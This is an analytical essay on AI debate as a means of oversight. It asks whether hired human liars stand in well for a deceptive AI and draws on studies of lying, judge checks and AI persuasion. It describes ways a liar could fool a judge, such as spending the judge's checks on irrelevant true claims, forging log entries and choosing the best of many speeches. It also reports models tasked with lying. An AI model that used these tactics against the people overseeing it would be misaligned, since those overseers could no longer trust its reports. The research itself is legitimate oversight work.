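An informal experiment, which its author described in a 2026 forum post, found the opposite. The author used an AI model to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, debated each question with the description in front of them. The judge had no description, but could pick assertions from the debate and ask another copy of the model whether the text supported them. The author tried two judges, one the same size as the debaters and the other much smaller, and recorded how often the liar won:

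| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The author then read the debates that judges got right without checks but wrong with them. For the larger judge, the checker caused the error in about 60% of these. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text described the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the checker answered no, which undermined the honest debater. The smaller judge usually went wrong by checking a true but irrelevant statement by the liar and then trusting the liar's conclusion.

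This evidence is weak because it comes from one person's forum post about fairly old models, and the author stopped when the money for computing ran out. The faulty checker is mostly a design problem, as the author recognized, and exact string matching would avoid it. The zero at 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, too few to show that 20 checks are better than none.

But people also trust a speaker because of one irrelevant true statement, and string matching doesn't prevent that. The author hadn't told the liars to exploit this. A liar who knew that the judge had two checks could fill a speech with easy, true statements and hope the judge used the checks on those.

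AI judges can also rely too heavily on an incomplete record. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges missed faults that a damaged record left out, even though the texts they were given contained the contradicting evidence. When told that the record was incomplete, or when it was given less authority, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of the faults they had missed because of the damage. Claude regained seven of the eight it had lost, too few to be statistically significant, and the open-weight model Gemma barely improved. In a debate, the opponent can warn the judge that the record is incomplete and also say what is missing.

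A judge may need to see only a small part of the source, if it is the right part. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied how much source material AI judges saw when checking a text for errors. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, judges found 98% as many errors as they did with all of it. A better judge didn't make up for a missing source. On one set of claims, where guessing would score 0.5, the best judge scored 0.587 without the source, while the worst scored 0.775 with it.

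That fits with debate judges doing well when they see only 3.5% of a story. However, the 11% was the part closest to the claims in question, and no liar helped choose it. A dishonest consultant chooses nearly everything the judge sees, whereas in a debate the honest side chooses half of the quotes.

### Where an AI could forge the evidence

Certification need not count as a weakness of human liars, because an AI can't forge a quote either if a developer runs its debates over a fixed set of documents with the same software. The software compares characters, and a cleverer debater can't change the result. A better liar might choose excerpts more skilfully, but that difference in effort or skill would exist with or without the quote rule. So the rule doesn't bias the human results towards optimism about debates over documents that software can check.

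Verifying quotations works unusually well for short stories because a story's text determines what happens in it, except where characters lie. A lab report, by contrast, can be genuine and still wrong. Software can confirm that a debater correctly copied a number from a spreadsheet or quoted an expert, but not that anyone measured the number or that the expert is right or honest. If the AI can edit the records, it could write a false log entry and later quote it, and the software would certify the quote. The developer would need a copy of the records that the AI had never been able to change.

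Michael and colleagues expect future debates to use other kinds of evidence. Debaters could run code through an interpreter to settle what a program does, link to web pages for open-ended questions, or propose experiments for the judge to run. Running the code seems about as good as a certified quote. A link shows what a page contains, but the content may be false, and the GopherCite paper notes that even Wikipedia has errors and that no list of trusted sources would cover every claim. Experiments are slow and expensive, so the judge would again be limited to a few checks. Some claims, such as how often something happens across thousands of cases, also can't be settled by a handful of excerpts.

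Forged quotes would probably hurt debate more than they would hurt consultancy. The "Cool War" consultant won without forging any, so forgery would have added little. The liar in the debate lost to a genuine quote about an invoice and, had forgery been possible, could have answered with an invented one. The honest debater's real quotes would also no longer prove anything.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that forgery lowers judges' accuracy from 84% to 70% in debates and from 60% to 50% with dishonest consultants. If accuracy with honest consultants stays at 88%, average accuracy in consultancy falls only from 74% to 69%, and debate's lead shrinks from 10 points to 1. An experiment with certified quotes could therefore overstate both judges' accuracy and debate's lead in a setting without them, whereas a harder-working liar increased the lead in the earlier example. The lead would shrink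 less if judges also stopped believing honest consultants. If accuracy with honest consultants fell to 78%, consultancy would average 64% and debate would lead by 6 points. Researchers could measure the real drops by rerunning the reading debates and letting each liar pass off one forged line as certified.

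## Reluctance to lie in people and in safety-trained models

Many people will give up money rather than tell a lie, even when nobody could catch them. If hired debaters feel the same way, they may defend a wrong answer less forcefully than an AI that doesn't mind deceiving people. The evidence that people dislike lying is strong, but most of it comes from people who were free to tell the truth, whereas a dishonest debater has agreed to defend whichever answer the experimenters assign.

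### What people give up to avoid lying

*Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) used a two-player game in which only one player, the sender, knew how much two options would pay. The sender told the other player, the receiver, that either option A or option B would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then picked one. Option A was always better for the receiver and option B for the sender, so a sender who said B would earn the receiver more was lying.

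A sender might avoid B out of concern for the receiver's income and not mind the lie at all. Gneezy therefore had other people choose between the same options directly, with no message to send. Receivers in the first game had followed the message about 80% of the time, so he carried out each direct choice with 80% probability. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, a later paper with the same main title, report these results:

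| Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | Lied to get B | Chose B directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

Having to lie cut the share of people who went for the selfish option by roughly half in each version.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in disguise*, removed the victim and any risk of detection. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and reported the first number they rolled. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but honest reports would be spread evenly across the six numbers.

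Of 389 first-time participants, only 6.4% reported the worthless 6. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so at most six times that share, or 39%, of the group can have been honest regardless of what they rolled. Another 35% claimed the full five francs. Some of them had really rolled a 5, so at most 22% of the group would always claim the maximum. Many of the rest lied but claimed less than the maximum. A 4 was reported by 27%, far more than the one in six that honest rolls would produce. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi think these people wanted to keep seeing themselves as honest and not greedy. When another group could choose a payment without having to lie, 29 out of 34 took all five francs.

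Many researchers have since repeated the die experiment or run something close to it. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 such studies, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. They put all the reports on one scale, which for payments above the honest average is

(payment − honest average) / (maximum payment − honest average).

A group of honest people scores 0 on average, and a group in which everyone claims the maximum scores 1. The actual average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the potential gain from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference.

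Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. People lied less when a computer made the random draw and the experimenter could look up the true result. They lied more when high draws were common, which made a high report look less suspicious. When the share of high draws rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who misreported a low draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. Only two of the many explanations considered fitted all the data, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest.

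### When lying is the job

Both wishes should matter less in a debate experiment. A dishonest debater who argues for the wrong answer is following the rules of the game, unlike a die-roller who reports a 5 after rolling a 2. Lying also has little effect on the debater's reputation, since everyone involved knows that the experimenters assigned the sides. In the 2023 reading debates, participants couldn't see who the others were until they had filled in their feedback forms.

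Battigalli and colleagues give a more precise reason for thinking that permission matters. In their theory, a person feels guilty for leaving someone with less than that person expected. Player 1's utility is

u₁ = π₁ − θ × max(0, E₂ − π₂),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' payments, E₂ is what player 2 expected to receive, and θ is player 1's sensitivity to guilt.

Suppose the receiver in Gneezy's game expects $10 and will follow the message. In the second version, the receiver gets $15 if the sender tells the truth and $5 if the sender lies. Lying earns the sender an extra $1 but leaves the receiver $5 short of what they expected, so anyone with θ above 0.2 tells the truth. In the first version, the receiver falls short by $4 after the truth and $5 after a lie. Lying adds only $1 to the shortfall, so the sender tells the truth only if θ is above 1. In the third version, lying again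 leaves the receiver $5 short but earns the sender an extra $10, so θ has to be above 2. The theory therefore predicts the fewest lies in the second version and the most in the third, as Gneezy found.

If the receiver instead expects a lie, and so expects only $5, a lie does not disappoint them, and the theory predicts no guilt however large θ is. Battigalli and colleagues illustrate this with the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who lied to another player about the cards he had just held. The other player presumably knew not to believe him. Hellmuth wrote that he never lies outside poker but regards this sort of lie as part of bluffing.

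The judge in a debate is in much the same position as Hellmuth's opponent. Judges know that one of the two debaters is defending a wrong answer, and in the 2023 experiment a wrong verdict affected only their place on the leaderboard. By this theory, a liar in that experiment had almost nothing to feel guilty about. The freelancers in 2022 had slightly more reason for guilt, because their judges' bonuses depended on answering correctly.

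Reluctance to lie also depends on who takes the job. *Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) distinguishes people who never lie, people who lie whenever it pays, and people who lie if the reward is large enough. Abeler and colleagues left out studies in which people could choose whether to take part after learning the rules, so their average includes many people who never lie. Such people are unlikely to apply for a job that involves defending wrong answers, and even less likely to have spent a year on a university debate team, where members argue for assigned sides.

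The behaviour of the 2023 debaters also doesn't suggest much reluctance to lie. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues mention at least one *honest* debater who lied on purpose, thinking it would help them win.

### What reluctance might survive permission

Guilt about disappointing others only partly explains why people avoid lying, as Battigalli and colleagues acknowledge. Some lies leave both people better off, and Erat and Gneezy (2012), in *White lies*, point out that everyone should tell such lies if lying itself didn't bother them. Yet many people dislike telling them. A debater might also dislike saying something false, even to a judge who expects it.

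Reluctance to lie could show up as partial lying. A student who rolled a 2 and claimed a 4 lied, but could have told a bigger lie. A debater could quote misleading passages and hint at the wrong conclusion without inventing an event in the story. An AI with no such reluctance would invent the event if it expected to get away with it.

However, a debater may avoid flat falsehoods just to improve their chances of winning. Michael and colleagues didn't tell judges to punish lies, but judges usually turned sharply against a debater they caught in an obvious one. Inventing an event is therefore risky when the opponent has read the same story. To tell whether debaters are reluctant to lie or just strategic, one would have to look at consultancy, where no opponent can expose a lie. If someone told outright lies as a consultant but avoided them as a debater, their caution in debates would be strategic.

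One experiment suggests that the threat of exposure doesn't deter people from lying much. Van de Ven and Villeval (2015), in *Dishonesty under scrutiny*, added an observer to Gneezy's game and in one version let the observer reveal the sender's lies to the receiver. Senders lied as much as before. But the observer gained when the sender did, so had little reason to expose the lies. An honest debater has a strong reason to expose them, so it would be risky to generalize from this experiment to debate.

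People may also get used to lying. Among 111 students who took part in the Zurich experiment at least twice, the estimated share of honest people was 27% the second time, and up to 42% lied to the maximum. If debaters also become less inhibited with practice, the later 2023 debates would be a better test than the earlier ones. But in their larger collection, Abeler and colleagues found that people claimed less when they reported repeatedly. It's hard to say which pattern would hold for someone who plays the liar eight times over several months with coaching in between.

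Signs of reluctance, such as nervousness, are also unlikely to make a liar much easier to spot. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled studies with more than 24,000 judges and found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. In the reading debates, the judge doesn't see or hear the debaters, so a reluctant debater would lose mainly by making a worse argument. The raters who scored the freelancers' work in 2022 found the arguments for wrong answers only slightly worse than those for right ones, so a large effect is unlikely, at least among arguments the freelancers could imagine.

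Some of the dishonest debaters may not have been lying. After each debate in 2023, the debaters rated how correct the official answer was. They called it a toss-up 10% of the time and leaned towards thinking it wrong another 3%. A debater could sincerely defend the "wrong" answer to such a question.

Experimenters could measure reluctance directly by asking debaters which answer they believe before assigning sides. On the same question, they could compare debaters who believe the wrong answer with debaters who know it's wrong but have to defend it. If the believers fooled judges much more often, the knowing liars would be arguing less persuasively than they could. Until someone runs this test, the best guess is that reluctance weakens hired debaters a little, but less than their lack of time or lack of practice at beating judges does.

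### Models that have learned not to deceive

AI companies train their models to be honest, and a model may keep following that training when an experimenter asks it to lie. Permission to lie removes most of a person's reasons for reluctance but doesn't undo a model's training. The misaligned AI that the liar stands in for would either lack this training or have learned to get around it.

GPT-4 was a bad liar in the 2023 experiment. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues think judges could often catch the model in a clumsy lie or get it to make a good case for the other answer, either of which strongly suggested it was defending the wrong answer. Judges never got such a sign from an honest consultant and stayed unsure.

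The gap between 87% and 74% could easily be chance, since it comes from only 76 consultancies. The gap between GPT-4's success rate as a liar (13%) and people's (40%) is much less likely to be chance. It is about three standard errors if half of the consultants in each group were dishonest.

Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 lied poorly partly because of its honesty training, but noted that their instructions might not have been good enough. GPT-4 also debated poorly when it was honest, so some of its failure must have come from lack of skill.

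*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a later experiment in which reluctance is easier to see. Several of the same New York University researchers worked on it, and their group gave up on it in 2024. The group wanted a wider gap between debaters and judge than access to a story provided. They hired five judges who couldn't program, showed them a short function and an input, and asked which of two outputs the function would produce. AI models argued for the answers, in debates or as consultants, and the judges could search the web. Each of two pilots had ten debates and ten consultancies.

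The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo and easy functions. One function counted the sentences that begin with the word "I", so the correct output for the input "Hello world" was 0. A consultant defending the answer 1 told the judge that the input met the condition through a "unique, conceptual logic" in the function, which didn't impress the judge. In a debate about another function, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible.

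For the second pilot, the group switched to Claude 3 Opus and harder functions. Claude refused to help if its instructions suggested lying or misleading, so the group deleted every such phrase. On easy questions, where Claude usually knew the correct answer, it would still refuse or switch sides and argue for the truth. This happened less on harder questions, but the honest debater also made more mistakes on those. To help the dishonest model argue more concretely, the group also gave it a doctored record of the program's execution, with false values that supported the wrong output, but this didn't help much.

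| | Debates judged correctly | Consultancies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, easy functions | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus, harder functions | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The postmortem rejects the apparent implication of these numbers that a second debater makes things worse. The group had wanted AIs that could exploit a judge's ignorance, but judges did so well in consultancy that the AIs clearly weren't doing so. A capable liar could have invented false but consistent rules for the programming language, and a judge who couldn't program might never have noticed.

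According to the published averages, judges in the second pilot put 65.6% on the correct answer with honest consultants, 87.5% with dishonest ones and 70% overall, so eight of the ten consultants must have been honest. The two sessions with dishonest consultants averaged 87.5%, so judges must have put at least 75% on the correct answer in both. The one wrong verdict therefore came from a session with an honest consultant. The same calculation gives five dishonest consultants in the first pilot, where judges made no mistakes. Dishonest consultants thus fooled judges in none of seven sessions. If they had been as successful as the human consultants in 2023, the chance of seven straight failures would have been about 3%. This is only a rough comparison because the tasks were very different, but the dishonest consultants were evidently poor liars.

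### Do models argue better for what they believe?

A model reluctant to lie could refuse the assignment, or it could comply but argue less well than it can. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for the second behavior in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and other questions without an agreed answer. They point out that a lie requires the speaker to believe the claim is false, which earlier debate experiments had never checked.

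Four models (o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google) answered 300 questions, each asked five times and then again in different words. A model's most common answer counted as its belief. The experiment kept only the 145 questions on which no model's answer changed with the wording. The models then debated in pairs, taking three turns of about 200 words each. When both debaters wrote at the same time, every pair argued each question twice, swapping sides the second time. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

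Carro and colleagues rated persuasiveness on an Elo scale, the system used to rank chess players. The best debater, o3, scored +110.7 overall, Claude Sonnet 4 scored +12.9, and the other two models scored below zero. In both debate and consultancy, all four models scored higher when they argued for their own belief than when they argued against it.

This could be evidence of half-hearted lying, but the judge's preferences could also explain it. Suppose all four debaters and the judge lean towards keeping a promise over gaining some small benefit. Whoever argues for the promise is then defending both its own belief and the side the judge prefers, so it will win more often even if every model argues both sides equally well. Swapping sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't make the two positions equally easy to defend. The judge seemed to have firm preferences. Across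 the 24 judgments of each question in these debates, it chose the same position 84.5% of the time on average, and Carro and colleagues conclude that its prior beliefs played a substantial role.

Two of their other results count against the idea that the models were reluctant to argue insincerely. They had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments by the same model, one for its belief and one against, without saying which was which. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. When the models could choose a side and knew that the judge probably disagreed with them, they often argued for the judge's belief instead of their own. A model with strong scruples about insincere argument wouldn't do that so readily. Overall, the experiment shows that belief and success are correlated, but not that safety training made the models hold back.

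### Whether newer models still lie badly

The 2023 and 2024 results show that a safety-trained model can be a worse stand-in for a misaligned AI than a person is. GPT-4 had read the story, never got tired and could write faster than any student, but it fooled judges only a third as often as people did.

That need not be true of every model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges were right after only 48.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's consultancies. If half of those consultants were dishonest and judges had detected 87% of them, as they did with GPT-4, judges would have been right with only about 11% of the honest consultants. That is hardly believable, so judges can't have detected Opus 4.5's dishonesty as often as GPT-4's.

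But it may not have been a good liar either. About half of the judges started with a false belief, so accuracy would have been close to 50% if the consultants had changed nobody's mind.

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues give clearer evidence that safety training needn't make a model less persuasive when it argues for something false. The standard version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as persuasively as a version with its safety guardrails removed. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and companies may have trained newer ones more firmly against deception. A model might also promote a conspiracy theory fairly willingly but refuse to defend a wrong answer about a piece of code.

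Experimenters can check how well their own model deceives before relying on its debates. The postmortem used consultancy accuracy partly for this purpose, and the most informative measure is how often the *dishonest* consultant fools the judge. If it almost never does, high accuracy in debates is little evidence of how judges would fare against a capable deceiver. The remedies the group hadn't tried include fine-tuning and using a "helpful-only" model, meaning one without the training against lying and misleading. Training a debater to win has a similar effect, since it rewards whatever persuades the judge. Michael and colleagues warn that if experiments use only models already trained to be honest, the most successful lies could go undiscovered until much more capable AIs find them, and honest debaters would then have had no practice in answering them.

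## Contests in persuasion between AI and expert humans

GPT-4 was a worse liar than the students in 2023, but newer models have beaten people at persuasion, including people with years of practice. If a model can change more minds than a champion debater can, a hired debater may be a weak stand-in for it. In the trials where newer models won, however, each listener talked to a single persuader and heard from no opponent. That setup is closer to consultancy than to debate, so it is not obvious how much of the AI's lead would carry over.

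### AI against laypeople, canvassers and champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* and preregistered the designs and main analyses. The experiments took place between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy position, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether the persuader was a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

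The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade mainly by giving information. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved listeners relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
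| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers, who had competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations at work. All the elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions everyone would argue, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and earned bonuses of about £8.50 per conversation, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The freelancers in the 2022 reading experiments had worked for far smaller rewards.

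No individual stood out as the AI's equal. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, and the best came to 9.9 points, 4 below the AI's average. These estimates pull each person towards the average for their group, which could hide a star. But without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level, when chance alone would be expected to produce about 16. (There are more estimates than people because some debaters took part twice.)

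In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.4 pence and the AI by 17.2 pence. When the researchers contacted listeners again in September 2026, they found that the effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders, and they could no longer detect the effect on donations. This fading would do little to protect a debate judge, who gives a verdict straight away.

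The researchers also tried to help the debaters catch up. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and read its instructions. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point in their place. The debaters then wrote messages 19% longer than before, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points. (Before coaching, its lead was 6.0 points if one uses only the AI's results from the first experiment. The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling three experiments.)

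The liars in the 2023 reading debates had much less help than this, but the coaching result suggests that a few more sessions wouldn't have made them good substitutes for the best AI persuaders, at least in this kind of conversation.

### An AI held to human length and speed

The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI to the second experiment that was constrained to reply in about 51 words after a delay of about 92 seconds.

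Holding the models to that length was harder than it sounds, because they didn't reliably follow a word limit. The researchers therefore changed the limit in the instructions every day. If the debaters averaged E words per message, the model had averaged M so far, and a share p of the planned data was in, the next target was

(E − pM) / (1 − p).

If E is 54 and a model has averaged 60 words by the halfway point, the next target is (54 − 30) / 0.5, or 48 words. This made the averages match by the end, though individual messages could be longer or shorter.

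Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from throughput, or how much argument and how many checkable claims a speaker produces in a given time. An automated system extracted the factual claims from each conversation and checked them on the web. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12.

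Several other results fit this explanation. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between the groups of human and AI persuaders. The constraint also lowered listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned, each by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by the persuader. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), randomly assigned different persuasion instructions and also found that conversations with more claims tended to persuade more.

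However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters tied with a constrained AI that made over twice as many. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. Something else in the debaters' messages must have made up the difference, perhaps better choice of claims or a better sense of what the listener cared about. The constraint also changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which change removed the AI's lead.

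The constrained AI wrote about a sixth as many words per message but kept roughly 70% of its persuasive effect (9.7 points out of 13.8). *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested AI arguments *against* conspiracy theories, found something similar. Roughly halving the length of the AI's messages very probably left at least half of the effect intact. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument weakened the effect sharply, but an AI under a word limit can cut padding and still include many of its facts.

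A persuader who makes more claims doesn't necessarily make more true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A liar can keep inventing claims after an honest speaker would have run out of relevant facts, especially about a short story. Nobody in these conversations had the job of pointing out errors, though. Nobody had told the persuaders to lie either, so many of the inaccurate claims were presumably ordinary mistakes and exaggerations.

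We also can't infer from the trials how many wrong factual verdicts a persuader would cause. The question of whether Britain should keep the monarchy has no factually correct answer. And a 4-point change in agreement doesn't mean 4 more wrong verdicts in 100, because a judge who already leans heavily one way might not change sides.

### Persuading people of wrong answers

A quiz experiment comes closer to what a dishonest debater does. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 people in the United States. Some took a ten-question quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might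 be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They had between two and three minutes per question.

Every question had two options. Some questions tested general knowledge, and some asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Others paired a real answer with an invented one. For example, one question asked whether the Incan or the Shiamesh civilization lacked a written language, and a persuader assigned the wrong answer had to argue for the Shiamesh, who are fictional. Persuaders knew the right answers, except for the forecasts, where they saw recent trends instead. The 50 most persuasive people each earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic payment, and the most accurate quiz takers could earn the same amount.

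| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Lying human persuaders lowered that accuracy by 7.8 points, and Claude lowered it by 15.1 when it lied. On a measure that scored forecasts by whether the quiz taker followed the recent trend, Claude steered people to its assigned wrong answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders, a gap of 10.3 points (95% interval 5.9 to 14.8).

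Claude showed little reluctance to do the task. Its instructions presented the quiz as a consensual game, said that lying was allowed, and told it never to reveal which side it was on. The older Claude 3 Opus had sometimes refused or switched sides in the code debates, even with every mention of lying removed. Whether a safety-trained model can be used as a liar evidently depends a lot on the model, the task and the wording of the instructions.

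The quiz is close to a consultancy in which the adviser lies about half of the time. Averaging accuracy with honest and lying advisers gives 70.2% for human advisers, the same as people scored alone, and 68.8% for Claude. Replacing the human adviser with Claude lowered accuracy by 7.3 points when the adviser lied, but raised it by 4.4 points when the adviser told the truth, which offset much of the loss. The earlier invented examples had no such gain, because they kept accuracy with honest consultants fixed while the liar improved.

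Claude's lead over people also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points, counting both kinds of persuasion, and fell by roughly a point with each further question, while people's persuasiveness stayed level. In a follow-up analysis, Schoenegger and colleagues traced the decline to Claude's lies, as quiz takers became less willing to follow it when it argued for wrong answers but not when it argued for right ones. Those who had resisted one lie were especially likely to resist later ones. The judges in the 2023 reading debates had much more chance to learn, since they took part for months and saw the correct answer after every session. An AI that fools a judge in the first debate might do worse in the twentieth, unless it also learns from its failures.

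The quiz seems consistent with the throughput account, even though Claude was instructed to be very concise. Its messages averaged 29 words, about half the length of the elite debaters' messages in the other trial, but the people in the quiz averaged only 13. The chat records contain 9,027 messages from Claude and 3,538 from people, for almost equal numbers of quiz takers. Claude therefore wrote between five and six times as many words in total, close to the ratio between the unconstrained AI and the elite debaters. This comparison is rough because the records had been cleaned.

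Schoenegger and colleagues also suggest that Claude was more persuasive because it sounded more certain. Words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" statistically accounted for part of its lead. Message length did too when tested alone, but not alongside other features of the writing. They hadn't planned this analysis, and it can't show that certainty caused the persuasion. If certainty did cause it, a character limit would be a poor defence, because short messages can also sound certain.

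### How much fits into 750 characters

The 2023 reading debates limited each turn to 750 characters, or roughly 125 to 150 words. This is more than twice the length of an elite debater's message in the persuasion trials but about half the length of an unconstrained AI's. Debaters used some of this space for quotations and left some unused, so the average turn held about 80 words of their own prose.

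The debates were also short overall. At an average of 660 characters a round for 2.7 rounds, each debater wrote about 300 words. An elite debater who sent six messages of 54 words would write 324, and an unconstrained AI sending six would write more than 1,700. The reading debates therefore allowed about as much argument as the persuasion trials allowed the constrained AI, which did no better than people. Much of the AI's measured advantage may not appear in a debate this short. If so, replacing the student liars with a current AI would lower judges' accuracy by less than the persuasion results suggest.

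Consultancy gives a liar more room than debate does. A consultant can write up to 1,500 characters per turn, or 250 to 300 words, which is close to what the AI wrote without a length limit. Consultancies also ran for four rounds on average. A fast, fact-heavy liar might therefore gain more in consultancy than in debate, which would increase debate's lead over consultancy even as judges became less accurate in both. The GPT-4 consultants of 2023 didn't use the extra room, though. They wrote 926 characters per round, slightly fewer than the 1,004 that human consultants wrote, and 26% of what they quoted repeated their earlier quotes.

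A longer format could bring the AI's advantage back. Questions about a large codebase or a scientific dispute may need thousands of words from each side, and a person can't write that much as fast as an AI can. Some debates between AI models already use longer turns, such as the 200-word turns used by Carro and colleagues. An experiment with human liars and short turns would then be a poor guide to the longer format, because most of the extra claims would come from the AI, which the experiment left out.

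A second reason not to apply the tie with the constrained AI too directly to the reading debates is that only the persuasion trials had a time limit. In those trials, the researchers limited both length and time and blocked copying and pasting. People also couldn't type while waiting for the listener's reply, which put slow writers at a large disadvantage. In the reading debates, participants could log in whenever they liked, so slow writers lost nothing. This helps human debaters, but it could help an AI more. The delay in the trials only made the AI's replies later, but an AI could use the same delay to write a hundred versions of a 125-word speech and send the one most likely to win, even under a character limit. Some experiments with AI debaters have chosen speeches this way.

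Having an opponent also makes each extra false claim riskier. In a one-sided conversation, a listener has little reason to hold an additional false claim against the speaker. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story may quote the line that disproves it, and judges in 2023 tended to turn against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

However, a refutation can take more space than a lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false claim takes 15 words and an effective reply with a quotation takes 40. In a 120-word turn, the liar can make eight claims and the honest debater can answer only three. Doubling the limit leaves ten claims unanswered instead of five. Longer turns therefore favour the liar if judges assume that unanswered claims are true, but the honest debater wins easily if judges conclude from one exposed lie that the rest are probably false too. Neither persuasion trial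 had an informed opponent, so the results don't show which of these judges would do.

### When both debaters are AI

Even if AI were much more persuasive than people in a debate, that alone wouldn't favour the lie. The 4.6 points are the difference between an AI and a person. With copies of one AI on both sides, the honest debater would have the same speed, knowledge and supply of facts as the liar. The judge's accuracy depends on how much better the model argues for one side than for the other.

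The quiz results allow a rough estimate of how accurately people would answer after hearing both a truthful debater and a lying one. People taking the quiz alone gave about 2.36 right answers for every wrong one, or 70.2% accuracy. Advice from a truthful Claude multiplied these odds by 1.99, and advice from a lying Claude multiplied them by 0.52. For human advisers, the factors were 1.51 and 0.70. If the two debaters' factors simply multiply, a debate between a truthful Claude and a lying Claude would give 2.36 × 1.99 × 0.52, or about 2.44 right answers for every wrong one, which is 71% accuracy.

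| Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Estimated judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 71% |
| Person | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Person | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% |

Replacing only the liar with Claude lowers estimated accuracy by about 6 points, to 65%. Replacing the honest debater as well restores it, because Claude's advantage over people was about as large when arguing for the truth as when lying. An experiment that matched an AI liar against a student would therefore measure 65%, which would reflect the unequal opponents more than the debates that developers intend to run.

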